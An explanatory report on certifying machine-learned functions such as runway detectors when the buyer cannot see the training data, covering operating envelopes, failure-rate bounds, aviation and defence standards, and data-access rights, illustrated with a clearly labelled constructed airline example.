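# Certifying the operating limits of a machine-learned function when its training data and side effects are uncertain

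## What the certificate has to say and why training data matters to it

Certification is a procedure in which someone gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Aircraft software and railway signalling go through it before they are used to carry passengers. Its methods were developed for software that people wrote line by line. A machine-learned (ML) function is a part of a system whose behaviour came from examples instead of written rules, such as a program that finds tumours in scans or recognises ships on radar. When a navy, an aviation authority or a hospital wants to use one, somebody there has to state the conditions in which it may operate and vouch for its behaviour in them, possibly without having seen the examples.

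### How an ML function is made

To build a model that finds runways in photographs, for example, developers collect images, and people give each one a label marking the right answer, such as an outline around the runway. The labelled images are the training data. The developers choose a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start more or less random, so the output is useless at first. A training program feeds in an image, measures the gap between the model's output and the label with a formula called the loss function, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Given n pairs of inputs and labels (x_i, u_i) and a model h_θ, the aim of training is to find weights θ that make the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(h_θ(x_i), u_i), small.

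Developers hold back two other sets of examples. They use the validation data during development, to compare versions of the model and to decide when to stop training. They keep the test data for the end, to estimate how often the finished model errs on examples it did not learn from. (Safety engineers already use "validation" to mean checking that a system suits its purpose.) The developers then freeze the weights and ship the model.

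Certification work has started with this labelled and frozen kind of machine learning, rather than with kinds that use no labels or learn by trial and error. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aircraft, rail and car makers, gives three reasons why the frozen model will differ from the ideal function. The chosen family of models may not contain that function, the search may settle on weights that are adequate but not the best, and the training data are only a sample of the inputs that could occur. A buyer generally cannot reconstruct that sample from the delivered model.

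Programmers write ordinary software by turning rules into code, whereas training derives rules from examples. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) starts its review of the research from the point that a specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes further and treats the set of training examples as the component's specification, which would mean that a buyer who has not seen the training data has not seen the specification. That specification is incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels.

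### Why evidence about code does not carry over

DO-178C, the main standard for certifying airborne software, depends on tracing code back to what its engineers intended. Engineers write requirements as "shall" statements, refine them, and link the code to the requirements it serves. Reviewers check the code against those requirements. Testers then run the program and measure structural coverage, the share of its statements and branches that their tests have exercised. For the most critical software, they must reach modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Three tests are enough: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. If the programmer forgot to check the gear, the warning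 will wrongly sound in the third test.

A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, has almost no decisions of that sort. For every input, the program performs the same steps. It multiplies the input by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Tracing also fails, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement, and a reviewer has nothing to compare the weights with.

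Code evidence is still useful. Suppliers train models on powerful computers and move them to small onboard processors, where reduced arithmetic precision or limited memory can change the output. Delseny and colleagues think existing standards can handle that step. Reviewers who follow those standards can establish that the aircraft computes the function the supplier trained. Whether that function is the right one depends on how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data and then fitted the model. In the same white paper, Delseny and colleagues find that DO-178C and its rail and automotive counterparts do not consider those activities.

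The Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, is a partial precedent. Its behaviour also depends on empirical data, and authorities accept it based on a standard with detailed tests for that one function. Delseny and colleagues were cautious about whether this approach would transfer to machine learning. A Kalman filter has few inputs and contains a model of the physical system, and its users can bound the errors from physics. There is no comparable physical model of what runways look like for a function that learns to recognise them.

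Aviation's standards bodies came to a similar view some years ago. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses how and why existing standards fall short for AI. In August 2025, the committees writing a new standard aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The draft covers only supervised models that do not change in use, and only up to assurance level C. The scale runs from E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has meanwhile proposed its own detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

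### The certificate as a conditional statement

Engineers have always attached conditions to reliability. The aerospace definition that Delseny and colleagues cite is the probability that an item performs a required function "under specified conditions" for a specified period. A certificate for an ML function can take the same shape:

Inside operating envelope E, the rate of dangerous failure is at most p, with confidence c.

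The operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which a function is approved for use; aviation and road standards call it the operational design domain. The bound p limits how often the function may fail in a way that could cause harm. The confidence c is how strongly the test results support that bound. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, then 3,000 independent trials would produce no failures about one time in twenty. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 such trials can therefore claim a rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

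The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been moving towards something like this. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements and then show that the deployed system meets them, including requirements for a model's expected error, the level of confidence in its output and its behaviour inside and outside its envelope. The requirements also cover data completeness, meaning that the data must cover the range of valid inputs.

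How small p has to be depends on the job. Regulations for large transport aircraft limit the loss of a highly critical function, such as flight control, to a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Machine-learning engineers usually count errors per example, while safety engineers count failures per hour. There is no simple conversion between the two, because a camera supplies many images a second and errors on neighbouring images tend to occur together.

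In this invented example, a cargo airline wants to buy a runway detector, a function that finds the runway in forward-camera images during an approach and outlines it on the pilots' display. The supplier delivers the trained model, a short description of the training data and a test report showing a high detection rate, but withholds the training images, which it considers trade secrets. The airline wants to use the detector for daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility. The detector fails dangerously if it draws the outline in the wrong place without warning the crew.

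The members of an organisation's acquisition community (a defence procurement term for the people who buy and approve its systems) need different things from the certificate. The programme manager has to know what evidence to demand before the contract is signed, because the supplier has little reason to give more afterwards. Engineers need E expressed in quantities that the aircraft's other systems can measure. Testers need a definition of failure that they can apply to a recorded approach without dispute. Safety reviewers need p to weigh it against the harm a misplaced outline could do, under a scheme such as MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. The approving official signs the whole sentence and has to be able to defend it.

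Uncertainty about the training data affects E first. The function may go wrong where the data have gaps, as the National Academies report warns. If all of the constructed supplier's images came from dry airports, "good visibility" would be too wide an envelope, because it includes wet tarmac. A training side effect, meaning behaviour that training produced and nobody asked for, is harder to deal with, because it can make the safe boundary depend on a condition that nobody thought to list. The same report describes a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Someone writing an envelope for that system would probably not think to exclude bears on grass. The runway detector might depend on approach lights in the same way, if every runway in its training images had them.

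The bound p depends on the mix of situations as well as on the model. Learning algorithms tend to achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases. Suppose that one approach in 200 is over a wet runway into low sun, and that the detector fails on a fifth of these. These cases alone add one failure per 1,000 approaches. If winter schedules double the share of such approaches, they add two failures per 1,000, even though the model is unchanged. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in training or testing and the mix in use. The same problem occurs in medicine when developers train an imaging system on a university hospital's patients and the hospital that buys it treats veterans or a rural population. Wrong labels add further uncertainty. A missing or misplaced outline can make the model worse, and if the same annotators also labelled the test data, the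 measured failure rate will be wrong too.

The confidence level c accounts only for chance in the sampling of trials. Its calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they have the same mix of cases as actual use, and that the test images were not used in training. The constructed airline cannot confirm the last assumption for the supplier's own test report because it has not seen the training images. The calculation also does not account for a cue shared by the training and test images. Three thousand correctly classified photographs of bears on snow would support a tight bound at 95% confidence, but that bound would be worthless for bears on grass. Some of this uncertainty remains even with good engineering. The National Academies report finds that the validity of ML components rests partly on assumptions that no one can check before deployment, including that the training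 data vary in all the ways that matter.

### Nagy's claim

*Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* (Nagy, 2021) states the dependence on data most bluntly. Bruce Nagy, a research engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center's Weapons Division, wrote the paper for an acquisition symposium of the US Naval Postgraduate School. The Navy's ordnance safety organisation funded the work because it was concerned that neither the hazard analysis in MIL-STD-882E nor the rigour of DO-178C would be adequate for learned algorithms.

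Nagy gives six reasons, most of them institutional, why the Navy needs measurable confidence in such algorithms before it puts them in weapons. Commercial safety guidelines are not rigorous enough for weapons, and the Navy's established programmes upgrade their systems under a process that does not account for how machine learning differs. Pressure to get AI to the fleet quickly makes oversight by knowledgeable review boards necessary, but the boards, including the one that reviews the safety of naval weapons and explosives, do not have enough guidance or tools. Nagy also thinks it wrong to expect sailors to accept AI before the acquisition community has measured how reliable it is in realistic conditions.

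The remaining reason, second on Nagy's list, is that acquisition communities "cannot identify and certify operational constraints" of an ML algorithm without confidence in the quality of its training data, including any negative side effects of the training process. For the term "negative side effects", Nagy cites Tom Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, which Nagy dates to 2018. The term was already in use in AI safety, where Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues (2016) had listed negative side effects among the problems that come from giving a system the wrong objective.

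Identifying the constraints means drawing the envelope E, while certifying them means vouching for p and c inside it. Knowledge of the training data could be necessary for one task and not the other, but Nagy does not separate them. Nagy's argument for both is that testers who look only at outputs learn nothing about the size and composition of the training set, such as how many examples show a failed sensor or a broken data link. Tests and inspections of the weights "might provide insights, but direct measurements of inputs will provide facts". Nagy proposes two such measurements and tries them on simulated data. The paper assumes that knowledge of the training data matters to both tasks, and it does not compare buyers who have examined the data with buyers who have relied on other evidence.

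Delseny and colleagues suggest that other evidence can partly replace confidence in the training data. If engineers can prove that the finished component meets its top-level requirements, it may be acceptable to relax some of the earlier steps, including data selection, but if the final checks are weak, the earlier steps need more effort. They describe a case in which researchers proved safety properties of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, including that it gives no unnecessary instructions to turn. Such a proof uses the network's weights and doesn't require access to its training examples. But the method handles only properties that engineers can express as linear combinations of variables, and it is unclear how anyone would express "there is a runway in this image" in that form.

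The regulators also differ in emphasis. EASA wants applicants to document the path from raw data to finished model. The FAA, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, worries that the draft aviation standard emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the deployed product too little. Yet when the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, a low-risk function whose advice the pilot can ignore, Collins's submission described the datasets and how the company had collected and curated them.

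The constructed airline needs the answer to decide where to spend its money. If Nagy is right, no number of test flights will make up for the missing images, and the airline has to negotiate access to them or walk away. If other evidence can replace the images, the airline needs to know which evidence, how much of it, and how much narrower an operating envelope it must accept.

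## Defining the operating envelope

AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, set up a machine-learning project to ask how an applicant could show that a system performs its intended function in all foreseeable operating conditions, which it said "may need to be bounded". Engineers bound these conditions by writing an operating envelope. They start from the intended use, list the conditions that can vary and give each a range. Then they exclude the combinations that the function will not have to handle and estimate how often each remaining one will occur.

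### From the intended use to a list of conditions

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies most of these steps to a system that estimates an aircraft's position from the runway in its nose-camera image. The paper takes the geometry of a landing from aeronautical standards and fixes six ranges. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. It may roll or yaw by up to 10 degrees either way, and its nose may point up to 8 degrees down.

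The team then narrowed the envelope for reasons that had little to do with flying. An object detector cannot determine on its own which of two parallel runways is the intended one, so they allowed only positions from which the aircraft could be approaching a single runway. They also required the runway to be fully visible and to have the standard stripes at its threshold. They excluded night and bad weather because Google Earth Studio, the program that generated their images, could not render either realistically. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which made the weather limit unnecessary. A buyer who reads only the finished envelope cannot tell whether a limit came from the image software or from tests in which the function failed.

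Someone has to translate "mist" into ranges of brightness and contrast, because a camera does not measure weather. Cappi and colleagues want a written reason for each such translation. EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to carry assumptions about the whole system over to its learned part, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

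The list of conditions can get very long. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) names conditions including temperature, cloud, sun angle, vegetation, surface hardness, wildlife, bystanders, radio traffic and possible enemy actions. It estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations. Engineers therefore have to decide which conditions matter before they have much evidence for that decision.

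Setting a separate range for each parameter also allows combinations that no pilot would fly. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, found that images sampled from the original cone included unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how a model would perform in service. Their revised envelope ties the ranges together. It allows up to 30 degrees of roll when the aircraft is more than 4,500 metres out, but only 10 degrees in the last 2,500 metres. They also dropped the restriction to single-runway airports, since airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

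The last step produces the operational profile, which gives the share of use that falls in each combination of conditions. If a share w_k of approaches takes place in combination k, and the function fails on a fraction p_k of those, the overall failure rate is

p = Σ w_k p_k.

The same function therefore has a different p for each operator. Bougacha and colleagues sampled aircraft positions evenly from the permitted ranges. This is a reasonable way to cover an envelope, but an error rate measured on those images applies to a mix of approaches that no airline flies.

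### Sorting the data that the function will meet

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work and allocates a portion of them to each subsystem, down to the learned model. It describes each portion with three kinds of parameters. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature or dust. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters specify whether the function must keep working with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Each parameter has a range and, where it matters, a distribution.

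One example is a learned component for take-off, whose envelope is defined by altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). The component must handle Mach 0 to 0.4 at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. In the example, the developers have too little data from below sea level, so they limit the model to sea level and above, and the component must handle lower airports in some other way. They then find that heavy cargo aircraft exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, which means the designers either meant to leave out cargo aircraft or missed a requirement.

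Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that could arrive in operation into six categories, each with its own consequences for the requirements.

| Category | Example for the take-off model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: inside the envelope | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | The model must perform well here, on new points as well as training points |
| Edge case: one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | The model must still be correct; a monitor can watch for extreme values |
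| Corner case: several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level | As for edge cases, unless the combination is impossible: no runway lies at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier: outside the envelope | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Another part of the system must keep it from the model; developers check whether the envelope should have included it |
| Inlier: an error has moved it inside | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft | Developers keep it out of training; in use, the system compares independent inputs |
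| Novelty: inside only because a parameter is missing from the list | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data came from | Developers must find the missing parameter before approval |

The novelty category matters most to a buyer who has not seen the training data. For example, the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warm air. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number can then give a response suited to different conditions, even though both inputs are within their ranges. Kaakai and colleagues concede that a monitor may be unable to detect such data in operation, because designers who knew to look for the missing parameter would have listed it. A check on the output will sometimes catch the consequences. Otherwise, the defence is to identify the parameters thoroughly at the start.

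The method came from the committees drafting the aviation standard, and its developers say its validation rests largely on committee consensus and, eventually, on regulators' endorsement. They do not compare engineers who used the six categories with those who did not, so it is unclear whether the categories help engineers find a missing parameter sooner.

Road-vehicle engineers usually work instead with scenarios, each a series of snapshots of a developing situation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving at night in the rain, defined as a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and precipitation above zero. A tester picks starting values within those ranges and runs the scenario. This suits traffic because the danger often lies in the order of events, such as a car braking just after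 a cyclist has pulled out, and a set of separate data points loses that order. But a vehicle can pass a long list of scenarios while whole regions of its input data remain untested, and developers cannot work out from the list what their training set should contain.

Kaakai and colleagues reject the road standards mostly for regulatory reasons, since aviation has its own rules and engineering practices. The two approaches can be combined, as Cappi and colleagues do by adding scenarios to their six ranges. These include crosswind landings in which the pilot points the nose into the wind and straightens it before touchdown. They also use the useful distinction that the road standard ISO 34503 draws between the envelope and the real-world conditions a system may encounter. Nobody can specify those conditions completely, so the designers must ensure that the system is off whenever it is outside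 its envelope.

### The 2023 runway study

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) is a good example because it takes a runway detector from hazard analysis to an estimated failure rate and gives numbers for nearly every step. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company that was developing autonomous cargo aircraft.

In a hazard analysis, engineers list each function, the ways it can fail and the harm each failure could cause. In the study's illustrative table, losing the aircraft's heading is catastrophic and may happen at most once in 10⁹ approaches. A wrong latitude is hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach. Failing to detect the runway is major, which gives assurance level C and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. This limit is looser because the detector does not operate the controls, and other parts of the system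 check its output against satellite navigation, the radio landing aid and the expected geometry of a runway. The draft aviation standard covers functions up to level C, so it would cover this detector.

The 10⁻⁴ target applies to runways the detector misses. The hypothetical airline is worried about misplaced outlines, so it would have to analyse that failure separately instead of reusing the target.

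Durand and colleagues next described the operating conditions as probability distributions, using two for illustration. The glide slope angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.3, cut off at 1 and 7 degrees. Distance from the runway follows a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 nautical miles, cut off at 0 and 4. A fuller version included roll angle, elevation, location and time of day. These distributions express an operational profile mathematically, but distance fits awkwardly because every approach passes through every distance. The resulting probability therefore describes a randomly chosen moment of an approach, and the chance that something goes wrong at some point during the approach could be higher.

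The team had 35,997 images. They trained on 23,442 real and 5,000 synthetic images, validated on 4,067 real ones and kept 3,488 real ones, from only nine flights, for the test. The synthetic images covered situations that are rare or dangerous to photograph, such as sun in the field of view or an aircraft at a bad angle. The team never split a landing between development and test, and they proposed that a separate certification team hold the test images.

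The most debatable choice was to train on every runway where the aircraft would operate. These runways, at the 65 airports that Xwing's airline served and at alternates for diversions, made up 80% of the development data. Overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, is normally considered a fault in machine learning. Durand and colleagues call theirs "healthy" because an aircraft that only visits known runways hardly needs a detector that works on others.

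In more recent work on runway detection, Bougacha and colleagues put about half of their 260 airports in the training set and the other half in the test set, so no test runway appears in training. Their results support a claim about runways in general, whereas Durand's would support a claim about a specific list of runways. A list seems sensible for an operator with a fixed network, as long as the certificate names the airports and someone monitors them for repainted markings.

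However, it makes the training data matter more. Durand and colleagues argue that the finished model and the test set are enough for certification, and that tracing the training data is good internal practice but may be less critical. But the nine test flights are unlikely to have reached all 65 airports. Confidence in the model at the other airports comes from knowing that their runways were in the training set, and an outside buyer could not confirm that without some record of the training data.

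The estimated failure rate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target of 10⁻⁴. The sampling algorithm was deliberately stopped after 33 iterations to show what an applicant could do about a bad result. One remedy was to narrow the envelope by activating the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which the paper says would meet the target. Under the paper's distance distribution, about 18% of the probability lies beyond 2 miles. To meet the target within 2 miles, more than 98% of the estimated failures would have to occur beyond that distance. That is possible, since distant runways are small in the image, but 33 iterations are weak evidence for it. The example shows how to gain reliability by narrowing the envelope and should not be read as a safety result.

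### Where the stated boundary and the real one part

People describe an operating envelope by physical conditions such as fog, sun angle and distance, but the function responds to patterns of pixels, some of which correspond to none of these conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three regions that people often confuse: the stated envelope, the conditions that the training data represent, and the inputs on which the model is correct. Engineers write down the first, and finding the second requires access to the training data. Nobody can map the third completely, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image.

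Dario and colleagues checked the public dataset that Cappi's team had helped to create against the landing cone. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%, were inside. They discarded the rest, trained a small detector and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. It made an error on about 20% of them, by a strict standard for how closely the predicted box must match the runway. They do not compare the test images by position, but their figures give an error rate of about 20% inside the cone and 22% outside, so the boundary hardly separated good performance from bad. The images had no record of weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. Most of the errors must have had causes that the six ranges do not capture.

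Cappi and colleagues asked which visual cues a runway detector should use. The four-sided shape, the sharp edge and the main markings are essential. The colour of the surrounding land should make no difference. Tyre marks fall in between. People use them, perhaps without noticing, but some runways have few. If all the training images showed busy runways, a detector could learn to depend on tyre marks, as the bear detector did on snow, and fail on a newly resurfaced runway even in perfect weather.

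An experiment by Bougacha and colleagues shows how strong such a dependence can be. They generated images of the same set of airports with five programs and trained a separate model on each program's output. The model trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on images from the other four sources. All the images covered the same envelope of airports, angles and distances, but they differed in how the programs drew the runways. A buyer who tested only on X-Plane images would have missed the effect of that difference.

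Unknown training data makes the boundary of the operating envelope uncertain. If a feature never varied in training, nothing in training made the model insensitive to it, so the model's response to a change in that feature is unpredictable. A buyer who has the training images can search them for such features, but may still overlook one. Without the images, the buyer doesn't know which features to test first.

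A cautious buyer therefore limits the envelope to conditions in which someone has tested the function, because test results are evidence of what the developers built, not just what they intended to build. Defining the envelope by the airports, seasons and camera used in the tests also covers conditions that nobody thought to list, such as the tyre marks and paint at those airports and the quality of the camera's lens.

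Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derived operating envelopes from recorded data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The obvious method, drawing the smallest convex shape around the data, wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points they checked in a region that should have been excluded. Their own method, which builds the envelope from small zones around individual data points, accepted 4.2% of the checked points, and 0.55% when they also supplied examples from the excluded region. They warn that the envelope shows where data are dense, and that it will include unsafe conditions if these occur in the recordings.

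A cautious limit also excludes valid conditions. With a threshold meant to reject only 10% of valid conditions like those recorded, the same method accepted 59% of the valid conditions in a wider sample for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part. The function would have worked in some of the conditions a buyer excludes this way. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained to find only runways inside their envelope still found more than half of those just outside it, but a buyer cannot know which ones it will find without testing there.

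### A constructed example with 1,024 combinations

The constructed airline's engineers turn "daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility" into five conditions with four levels each.

| Condition (constructed example) | Levels |
|---|---|
| Sun | behind the aircraft; overhead; ahead and high; ahead and low |
| Visibility | over 20 km; 10–20 km; 7–10 km; 5–7 km |
| Runway surface | dry; damp; wet; standing water |
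| Approach lights | none; off; dim; bright |
| Surroundings | fields; buildings; bare ground; water |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so flying each one even once would take 1,024 approaches, many in weather the airline would have to wait for. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA's guidance suggests dividing the conditions into boxes in a similar way. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) points out that the guidance does not specify how to measure whether the boxes are full enough.

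Testing every pair of values is more manageable. Five conditions with four values each form 10 pairs of conditions, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160. One landing approach covers 10 of these, so 16 well-chosen approaches can cover them all. These tests would expose a detector that always fails on wet runways when the sun is ahead and low. They could easily miss one that fails only when the approach lights are off as well, and a single approach provides little evidence about a failure rate.

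Exclusions are simple to write down. If the airline rules out standing water when the sun is ahead and low, that removes one pair of values and 64 combinations, leaving 159 pairs and 960 combinations.

The operational profile weights each combination of conditions by how often it occurs in service. Wet runways with the sun ahead and low account for 64 of the 1,024 combinations, or 6.25%, but for only one in 200 of the hypothetical airline's approaches. The detector fails on a fifth of these approaches, so a tester who weighted every combination equally would count 12.5 failures from this source per 1,000 total approaches, while the airline would experience one. Equal weights are still useful for finding the problem.

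Suppose that the airline has recorded its own approaches on dry and damp runways, with the sun anywhere except ahead and low, and with the approach lights on, in all four bands of visibility and all four kinds of surroundings. That gives at most 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 192 combinations, less than a fifth of what the supplier intended. Unless the airline has flown all 192, an envelope that includes them all goes beyond what it has tested. If its approaches cover only the 88 pairs of values within those combinations, the airline is assuming that no failure needs three or more conditions at once. Later tests with the approach lights off, for example, could widen the envelope to 288 combinations.

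Tyre marks would be a sixth condition. With just two levels, marked and unmarked, they would double the original count to 2,048, and all of the airline's approaches might be in the marked half. Since the airline has not thought of tyre marks, its safest course is to approve the detector only for the airports where it recorded those approaches, and to test again when one of those airports resurfaces a runway.

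## What the buyer is allowed to see of the training data

Anyone looking through the hypothetical supplier's training images might notice that every runway had tyre marks. The airline may look only if its data rights allow it. Data rights are the contract terms that govern what data a buyer may see, keep and use. A buyer can get all the data with its labels and history, a sample of it, documents that describe it, or nothing. The table applies the first three levels of access to questions the airline might ask.

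| Question (constructed example) | All the data | A random sample | Documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many training images show a wet runway? | The airline counts them | It estimates the share | It reads the supplier's figure, if there is one |
| Are the runway outlines in the right place? | It can recheck any of them | It estimates the error rate | It learns how the annotators worked |
| Did the supplier test on images it had trained on? | It compares the two sets | It may find some duplicates, but cannot rule out others | It has the supplier's word |
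| Does every runway have tyre marks? | It can look | It will probably notice | It finds out only if somebody thought to record this |

With no access, the airline can answer none of these questions and has only the detector's outputs to go on.

The history of a dataset records where each item came from, who labelled it and which items the developers discarded. For example, a developer who deleted blurred images as faulty may have deleted most of the images taken in rain. A buyer who sees only the final dataset would then find few rainy images and not know why.

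A sample takes less work to check, and a tester can calculate what the sample is likely to miss. If a share s of the training images has some feature, a random sample of n images contains none of them with a probability of about (1 − s)ⁿ. Suppose that one in 200 of the hypothetical supplier's images shows a wet runway in low sun. A sample of 300 would miss them all about 22% of the time, and the airline would need about 600 to bring that down to 5%. Duplicates are harder to find. If the supplier had 20,000 training images and had also used ten of them for testing, a sample of 600 would include at least one of the ten only about 26% of the time. These figures assume that the airline chooses the images at random from a complete index. They don't apply if the supplier chooses the images, because it will probably choose good ones.

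### Data cards and model cards

In many purchases, a buyer can expect no more than documents. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) describes a data card as a document that explains how a dataset came to be as it is, including its sources, how people collected and annotated it, and its intended use. A model card is a short document that comes with a trained model and gives its test results under various relevant conditions and the uses its developers intended.

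Data cards help a buyer decide what to ask next. If the hypothetical supplier's card listed 40 airports, all in dry regions, the airline would know to test on wet runways first. But a card's summary can hide important combinations of airport and weather. "Forty airports in varied weather" would be true even if every wet runway in the data were at the same airport.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets federal purchasing policy, requires agencies to ask for model, system or data cards when they buy large language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) notes that vendors rarely produce all three, and advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Hickok (2026) criticises the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Any card that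 nobody outside the vendor has checked against the data has the same weakness.

### Why suppliers hold data back

When suppliers withhold training data, it is usually to protect trade secrets. Collecting and labelling thousands of runway images is slow and expensive, and a rival who obtained the collection could train its own detector on it. Some suppliers have no right to share their images, for example because they licensed them from a mapping company on terms that allow training but forbid passing the images on.

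Privacy rules restrict medical data in particular. A supplier can remove names and dates from scans before showing them to a hospital, but it may also have to remove the patients' ages or the clinic that treated them. The hospital would need those details to judge whether the patients resemble its own.

Confidentiality can keep the buyer and the supplier from seeing each other's data. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that the Department of Defense (DoD) may have no access to a company's proprietary training data, while the company may not be allowed to see sensitive DoD data that would improve its model. A supplier without access to the DoD data has to find or generate substitutes, and the buyer has even more reason to want to see those substitutes.

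Other suppliers cannot fully account for their data even if they want to. Developers often start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general collection, and train it further on their own examples. This saves time and data because the model can already recognise edges, textures and common shapes. If the supplier in the constructed example worked this way, it could hand over every runway image it owned and still be unable to say what was in the earlier collection.

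The clearest official treatment of this problem concerns language models, which agencies often buy through resellers or as part of a larger product. OMB expects more information to be available the closer the seller is to the original developer, and says a reseller's answers depend on whether that developer is willing to cooperate. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies. The clause distinguishes fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code, from open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but the buyer may still be unable to see its training data.

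GSA's clause took effect in October 2026 and makes the contractor responsible even for a model it does not control, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The agency can therefore hold the contractor to account, but the clause doesn't give the contractor the missing records. A buyer can at least require the name and exact version of any pretrained model, then look up what the original developer has published and learn of faults that other users find.

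### What US defence policy asks for

Manual 5000.101 requires the programme manager to ensure that the organisations running operational and live-fire tests have access to the training data, its metadata (the information recorded about each item, such as date and source) and the model's technical specifications. Operational testing tries a system under realistic conditions of use, while live-fire testing examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. The programme manager must also work with the developer to make the relevant datasets, trained models and data rights available to the wider test team.

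The manual requires data cards and model cards in the test strategy as well, so it treats them as an addition to the data. It also lists what testers should help the programme manager put into the contract:

- access to the developer's computing environment and the system that tracks versions of its work;
- the training and validation data;
- the model's architecture and weights;
- the training method, including the settings the developers chose.

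The detail must be enough for testers to evaluate the developer's own performance results. Separate rules in the manual keep an independent test set away from the developers.

These duties fall on the department's own staff, while a supplier owes only what its contract says. If the contract doesn't require the supplier to give access, the programme manager who signed it must still provide that access but cannot compel the supplier to grant it.

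The manual concentrates on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) because its test procedures are the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until procedures for them mature. The manual would cover a runway detector like the one in the constructed example if the military bought one, but not a language model that plans missions. The Pentagon has since issued contract templates for language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask vendors about training, depending on the system's use and risk. The templates enforce principles on truthfulness and political neutrality, but do not extend the manual's access rules to language models.

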